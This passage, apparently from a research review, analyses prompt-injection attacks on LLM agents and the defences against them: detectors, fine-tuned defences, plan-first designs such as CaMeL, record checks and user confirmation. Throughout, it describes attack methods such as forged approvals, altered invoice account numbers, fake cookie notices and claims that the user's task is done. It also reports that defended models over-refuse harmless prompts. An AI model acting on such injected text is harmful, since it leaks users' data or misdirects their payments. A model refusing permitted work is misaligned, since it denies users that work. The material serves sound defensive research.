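Evidence about harm is the weakest. Damianakis and Psounis broke down thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on products such as Slack, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT Atlas. Three presented the harmful act as a routine step or gave it an innocent purpose. One of these was EchoLeak, and the other two posed as a connectivity test and a learning exercise. Most of the remaining attacks used direct orders, sometimes with encoding or forged markers, to make agents leak private data or run an attacker's code. Much of the attackers' ingenuity went into getting the text to the agent, for example in a comment that human reviewers couldn't see.

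The thirteen cases show that commands can lead to serious harm, but most are demonstrations by security researchers, who need only one attack that works and have no reason to write a convincing story if an order is enough. These demonstrations show what could have happened rather than what anyone lost, and losses from undetected false invoices wouldn't appear among the thirteen cases.

### How the mix changes a result

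The mix of attacks in a dataset can greatly change the attack success rate reported for the same agent. Suppose again that commands succeed against an agent 1% of the time and plausibility attacks 20% of the time. A dataset with 90% commands gives an attack success rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. An even mix gives 10.5%. A reader comparing the two rates could easily think they came from different agents, one more than three times as safe as the other.

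The mix of attacks in a dataset can also change which defence scores better. In this invented example, defence A stops most command attacks but has no effect on plausibility attacks, while defence B halves the success rate of both.

| | Commands | Plausibility attacks | 90% commands | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10% | 20% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Defence A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
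| Defence B | 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Defence A looks better on the first dataset and defence B on the second. The ranking changes when commands make up about 71% of the attacks. A developer who used the first dataset to choose would pick A, which would be a mistake if the agent mainly faced false invoices.

Researchers can avoid most of this by reporting the two rates separately. Readers could then calculate the result for whatever mix of attacks they expect. Damianakis and Psounis similarly propose publishing, for every benchmark, the share of attacks in each of their six classes.

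Measuring separate success rates still requires enough attacks of each kind. If only 10 of 100 attacks are plausibility attacks and two succeed, the observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could reasonably be from about 6% to 51%. With 50 such attacks and ten successes, the range narrows to between 11% and 33%. Even a careful researcher therefore can't measure the success rate of plausibility attacks precisely with a dataset dominated by commands.

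Attacks that combine an override with a false approval need their own category, because counting them as both types would bring the two rates closer together.

### Why datasets should still contain commands

Commands are easy to write and reuse. A single template can carry hundreds of different requests, whereas a false approval has to suit its setting. Commands are also easy to label, because a person can usually recognise an order to disregard the user's instructions as an attack without knowing what the user asked for.

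Researchers can also use fixed commands to compare models over time. If they run the same override on a model from 2024 and one from 2026, a change in the result can't come from better attack writing. It could come from training on that exact phrase, so such tests work best for checking that old weaknesses haven't returned. A sudden rise in the attack's success rate would be a clear warning, and researchers could check for one before each release with little effort.

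Many agents also run on small or older models, which cost less. Generic orders often worked on the small Qwen3-4B, so operators who use such models can't assume they will resist these orders as well as frontier models do.

Finally, legitimate requests rarely look like injected commands, so refusing such a command almost never blocks something the user wanted. The attack success rate alone is therefore a fair measure of how well an agent handles command attacks, as long as the agent also completes the user's task. The same rate can be badly misleading for plausibility attacks, which are harder to tell apart from legitimate requests.

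### Why plausibility attacks are hard to label

A person labelling a plausibility attack has to know what the user delegated, who sent the text and what it asks for. Existing datasets often leave out some of this. In the PIAtlas study, for example, the labeller saw each template with the attacker's request removed. The request matters because a claim that the finance department has approved something may be enough to authorise a refund but not the release of staff home addresses.

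Chang and colleagues kept the requests and the user's tasks, but couldn't always tell whether the system trusted the source of the text, because AgentDojo and IPIArena don't specify this. Whether a message is an attack can depend on that trust. In their example, an email asks for details of a share offering, which may be a legitimate request if a colleague sent it and an attack if a stranger did.

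Labellers can disagree about whether an attack is on-topic even when they have the information. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker orders a separate transfer that would reveal which music service the user subscribes to. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled the attack on-topic because both acts are payments, but the human label was off-topic because the transfer has nothing to do with the bill. Chang and colleagues also treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but noted that a travel company might reasonably define topics differently. Labellers have even more room to disagree about what a user has implicitly authorised.

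The main obstacle to labelling cases is writing down the facts that would settle each one. For a forged approval, these include the user's request, the operator's rules, who is entitled to approve the act, and whether that person did. The labels themselves cost little. Chang and colleagues estimate that labelling all 1,049 cases in their test cost 91 cents with GPT-5.6-Luna and about $26 with the most expensive model.

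A useful dataset also needs to pair each attack with a legitimate version of the same situation, in which the approval is real. The dataset's creator has to decide whether the agent can look up that approval. If it can't, no agent could handle both versions correctly, so researchers should report those pairs separately. Zhao and Lin built 100 tasks this way using pairs of simulated companies, which takes far more work than adding another override command to a list.

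Without the twins, an agent could get a perfect score by rejecting every claimed approval, and the results would not show that it also rejected the real ones.

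## Which defences work against each kind

A developer can screen text before the agent reads it, train the model to resist attacks, or restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Screening and training work best against command attacks, because an order to drop the user's task is suspicious in itself. A plausibility attack, such as a false approval, can look exactly like a genuine message, so stopping it depends more on restricting what the agent can do and checking whether the claim is true.

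### Detectors and reminders

A detector is a separate classifier that screens text for signs of an attack. Reminders need fewer resources. For example, the developer puts delimiters around outside text or repeats the user's request after it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both defences on the small model Qwen3-4B, with 420 AgentDojo cases for each of five attack wordings. The table shows the attack success rates for three of the wordings, all of which count as commands under the truth test. The last column is the average over all five.

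| Defence | Plain override | Message posing as the user | Forged chat markers | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 27.4% | 46.2% | 44.5% |
| Delimiters | 17.4% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 43.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 20.0% | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| PIGuard | 4.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 33.8% |

Delimiters helped a little against overrides and hardly at all against the other two kinds of attack. Prompt Guard stopped every override but missed most of the messages posing as the user. Both detectors discard the whole document when they flag part of it, so the agent completed fewer user tasks. An attacker who can't redirect a payment can therefore still prevent it by adding text that the detector flags.

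Detectors are less reliable against plausible text. Neither version of Prompt Guard was useful for recognising the false claims of authority in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 320 attacks written to fit the documents that contain them, such as a note in an electricity bill asking for a second payment as a service charge. Against GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time with no defence, 34.7% with delimiters and 12.8% with the InjecGuard detector. InjecGuard therefore cut the success rate by more than half, but it also blocked at least one action in 20% of tasks that contained no attack.

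Legitimate documents often contain instructions too, such as a checkout page that asks the visitor to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes at least one such helpful instruction in each of 60 tasks. Two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, flagged so many of these instructions that the agent completed almost no tasks.

### What trained defences learn to refuse

Fine-tuning a model on labelled attacks can cause similar mistakes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on the open models Llama 3 and Mistral. It used only harmless prompts, so every refusal was an error.

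The first test measured how often the model refused each of two unrelated exam questions placed in the same prompt. The table shows the results for MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

| Model and training | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
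| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models had learned to treat whatever came second as suspect. This is predictable, because the attack in their training data is usually an extra instruction after the legitimate one, and a second exam question has the same structure.

The second test used 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts. ProtectAI flagged 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of the ordinary prompts. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, so the researchers removed the trigger words and ran the 113 prompts again. ProtectAI's rate fell to 23.8%, but Lakera Guard's fell only to 47.7%. The words therefore explain most of the difference for ProtectAI but only about a fifth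 of it for Lakera Guard.

A third test was meant to show that the defended models do worse on topics missing from their training data. Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ. But most of the averages in this test match those from the paired questions, so the test can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar topic from the effect of a question coming second.

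The study contained no attacks, so it doesn't measure how many pretexts these defences miss. But its results suggest that a model might miss a false approval written in ordinary business language if it has learned to look for suspicious words in suspicious places. Li, Yu and colleagues propose training on harmless examples that resemble attacks, but they haven't tested whether this would weaken protection against real ones.

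### Why more training attacks can give a weaker defence

Developers also train models on attacks that automated tools find. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two such tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write injections through reinforcement learning, earning a reward when one works. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

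The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. Two of the attacks were adaptive, with about 250 attempts per task. Against whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 19 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy on 11 (27.5%). *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the researchers had chosen these 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The rates are therefore much higher than they would be on typical tasks.

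The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, which used a different model or training method, but only by one or two tasks out of 40. In the third, it gave the stronger defence by one task. Most of the evidence that the larger collection was worse comes from a single pair of models.

He and colleagues think that the larger collection mostly repeated a few strategies. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

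To test this account, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They scored how well the list explained a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two rounds. This supports the claim that both tools reused the same strategies, but doesn't show that the repetition caused the difference between the two defences.

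The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward for a successful attack that its current list of strategies doesn't explain. It regularly adds new strategies to the list, so repeating a discovery soon stops earning the extra reward. Its score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.6. The table compares the three collections when Qwen3-4B is retrained with reinforcement learning and with supervised training on examples of correct behaviour.

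| Tool that collected the attacks | Successful attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and gave the best defence, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The collections differed in size and sampling as well as variety, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from variety.

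These comparisons are evidence about variety but not directly about plausibility, because none of them separated commands from plausibility attacks. A collection could contain many strategies that are all commands. For example, pretending that a task is finished and then giving a new one is still a command under the truth test.

The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check that each planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Text from outside can supply data for that goal but can't authorise a new one. This should stop the agent from acting on a false approval for something the user never requested, but it would also stop the agent from acting on a true one. The check would miss an altered account number on a bill the user wants to pay, because the number would count as data for an authorised goal.

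### Limits that hold even if the agent is fooled

OpenAI recommends limiting an agent the way a company limits a customer-service worker. The worker can give refunds and gift cards, and some customers will lie to get them. The company gives the worker rules but expects some lies to succeed, so its software also caps refunds and flags possible phishing emails. A cap works the same way against commands and false stories because it doesn't depend on what the customer said. The company also needs a cap on total refunds, because even with a limit of $50 per customer, 1,000 successful liars would cost it $50,000.

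To decide where limits are needed, OpenAI looks for sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An attacker needs both. In the email assistant example, the inbox is the source and the tool for sending mail is the sink. If the user wants only a summary, removing that tool defeats both the order to send the file and the note about an approved acknowledgement.

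ChatGPT applies this idea through Safe Url, which checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url doesn't need to recognise the attack that caused the transmission. But it only protects against leaks, so it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong account. OpenAI reports no figures for how often it catches leaks or interrupts legitimate work.

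The timing of a limit also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about when an injection can leak more than the agent's normal work would reveal. Removing every tool an injection could call, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted content, prevents such leaks if the tools are never restored and each injection triggers only one call. If the agent reads an email and then a private record while it still has its sending tool, an injection in the email can leak the record. But removing the tool in time means the agent can't reply to the email.

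Some tasks require a dangerous tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox, which confines software to permitted operations, can't stop an agent from leaking data in a believable email if sending email is permitted. Protection then has to depend on what the agent sends and to whom.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Another way to limit an agent is to choose its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss at a fixed address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, but it can change the email's contents.

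A system called CaMeL takes this further by using two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program and can check where each value came from before calling a tool. The privileged model never reads the attacker's text, so an override can't change its plan. In the AgentDojo tests on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the success rate of plain overrides from 25.2% to 1.0%.

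Suppose the user asks this system to pay a bill. The program reads the bill, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and passes both to the payment tool. If an attacker has changed the account number, the program still runs as planned and pays the attacker. A rule against using account numbers from untrusted files would prevent this, but it would also block payment to every genuine supplier whose details appear only on the bill.

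In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish control-flow security, which protects the sequence of actions, from data-flow security, which protects the values those actions use. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the plan needs branches for situations such as a cookie notice. An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so the agent follows an approved branch and clicks the advertisement. They call this branch steering. The fake notice works like a plausibility attack, because clicking would be right if the notice were real.

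In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in other defences. They tested eight on GPT-4o-mini, including some that restrict which tools the agent can call. The strongest almost eliminated attacks that switched to an unauthorised tool, but did little better than no defence when attackers changed an argument or invented a fact that the agent's decision depended on. *MetaPI* (2026) observes that an agent can recognise that text came from outside and still act on a malicious value in it.

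Taking important values from the user's request can close part of this gap. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a defence that blocked every attack in its own benchmark. When the user's request included a delivery address, for instance, the plan used that address. This approach can't help if the user has asked the agent to find the value.

Fixing the plan early also makes agents less useful. Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on ordinary computer tasks. Many real tasks can't be planned in advance, because the agent learns what to do next from what it reads. Li, Wen and colleagues count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so results on that benchmark leave out most of the loss in usefulness. On their own benchmark, where every task needs replanning, CaMeL and two other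 defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks.

### Checking with the user, a record or the sender

An agent can also ask the user to confirm an action, but how well this works depends heavily on what the user confirms. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the approval lets the agent use its sending tool once. A malicious email can make the agent use that approval to send private data instead. If the approval covers the exact recipient and text, the agent can send only the reply the user saw.

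Exact approval works well against command attacks, because users can see that they didn't request the action. It is weaker against plausibility attacks such as an altered invoice, because the confirmation screen may show the attacker's account number, but few users know their suppliers' account numbers. The screen would help more if it showed that the number had changed since the last payment.

People also get tired of confirming actions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe ones. If an agent asks 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the user will see a fraudulent request about once every 20 days, after approving almost a thousand legitimate ones. The warnings given to employees at Twente seemed to wear off in two weeks, and they concerned a much rarer event. Asking also causes delay, because an agent that works overnight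 has to wait until morning for an answer. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences, 10 of which rely on people in some way, and consider it an open question how willing and able users are to help.

Checking a record avoids most of these interruptions. Weng and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, keeps a graph of everything the agent has read and done. If a document justifies a request "per compliance policy", ARGUS looks for a step in which the agent retrieved that policy from an authoritative source. If it finds none, it marks the claim as unsafe evidence. Before a consequential action such as a payment, ARGUS traces each of the action's arguments to the text that supports it. It then checks that trustworthy text alone would justify the action and that the action stays within the user's request.

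ARGUS cut the success rate of the 320 attacks from 28.8% to 3.8%, but used 24% more tokens than the undefended agent. The rate rose to 5.9% when people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks. They tested each final version only once, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The benchmark counts only text added to a document as an attack. If an attacker instead replaces the account number on a bill, ARGUS has no genuine number to compare it with, and the false one may look well supported. The agent would have to check the number against a protected register of suppliers.

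Authenticating senders addresses a narrower problem. A cryptographic signature can show that a message came from the user or a colleague. It would expose the forged earlier messages that worked well on Claude Sonnet 4.6, since text quoted in a stranger's email doesn't carry the user's signature. But it can't show that a genuine colleague is telling the truth or has the right to approve a refund. An attacker may also be an employee or have taken over an employee's account. Chang and colleagues note that trusting a source doesn't authorise every instruction in it, and that a malicious rule saved to an agent's memory can later return as trusted guidance, even if it came from an untrusted email.

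An agent that ignores everyone it can't authenticate will also turn away honest strangers, including new customers and suppliers. It could ask a person to verify each new contact, but that would bring back the delay and approval fatigue.

### Scoring a defence fairly

A defence can easily achieve a low attack success rate by stopping the agent from doing its work. Dongol points out that a monitor denying every tool call counts as secure under a formal definition that considers only leaks. The results for Weng and colleagues' 320 attacks show a milder form of this problem. "Blocked" means the defence stopped at least one action in a task with no attack.

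| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean tasks completed | Clean tasks with an action blocked | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | – | 65.9% |
| InjecGuard | 12.8% | 90.0% | 20.0% | 78.5% |
| Tool Filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 59.3% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 64.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 84.2% |

Tool Filter allows only the tools that the user's request seems to need, and MELON runs the agent a second time with the request masked to see which tool calls still appear. The combined score multiplies the share of attacks that failed by the share of clean tasks completed. MELON had the lowest attack success rate, but its combined score was slightly worse than with no defence because the agent failed so many clean tasks. With only 40 clean tasks, small differences in the completion rate mean little.

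Clean tasks may contain nothing that resembles a plausibility attack, so legitimate twins are a better comparison. Let a be the share of attacks that the agent carries out and r the share of twins that it wrongly refuses. A simple score is then

S = 1 − a − r.

The table applies this to four invented defences, each tested on 100 pairs.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Twins wrongly refused | S |
|---|---|---|---|
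| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Strict filter | 95 | 60 | 0.35 |
| Check against a record | 85 | 10 | 0.75 |

The strict filter stops the most attacks of any defence that does some useful work, but checking a record scores much higher. If the agent can't tell an attack from its twin, S is zero whatever it does, as the impossibility argument implies. A positive score therefore means the defence detects a real difference between them.

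S gives both errors equal weight, which would be wrong for a large payment, so researchers should publish a and r as well. They should also report how often the agent handled both members of a pair correctly. An agent that stops 80 of 100 attacks and accepts 80 of their 100 twins could be right about both in 60 to 80 pairs.

Command attacks rarely have twins, so researchers can test with ordinary tasks instead, as long as some of these contain helpful instructions like the request to log in. For both kinds of attack, researchers should lower an agent's score for each question it asks the user, and simulate a user who sometimes approves without reading. Otherwise, an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score.
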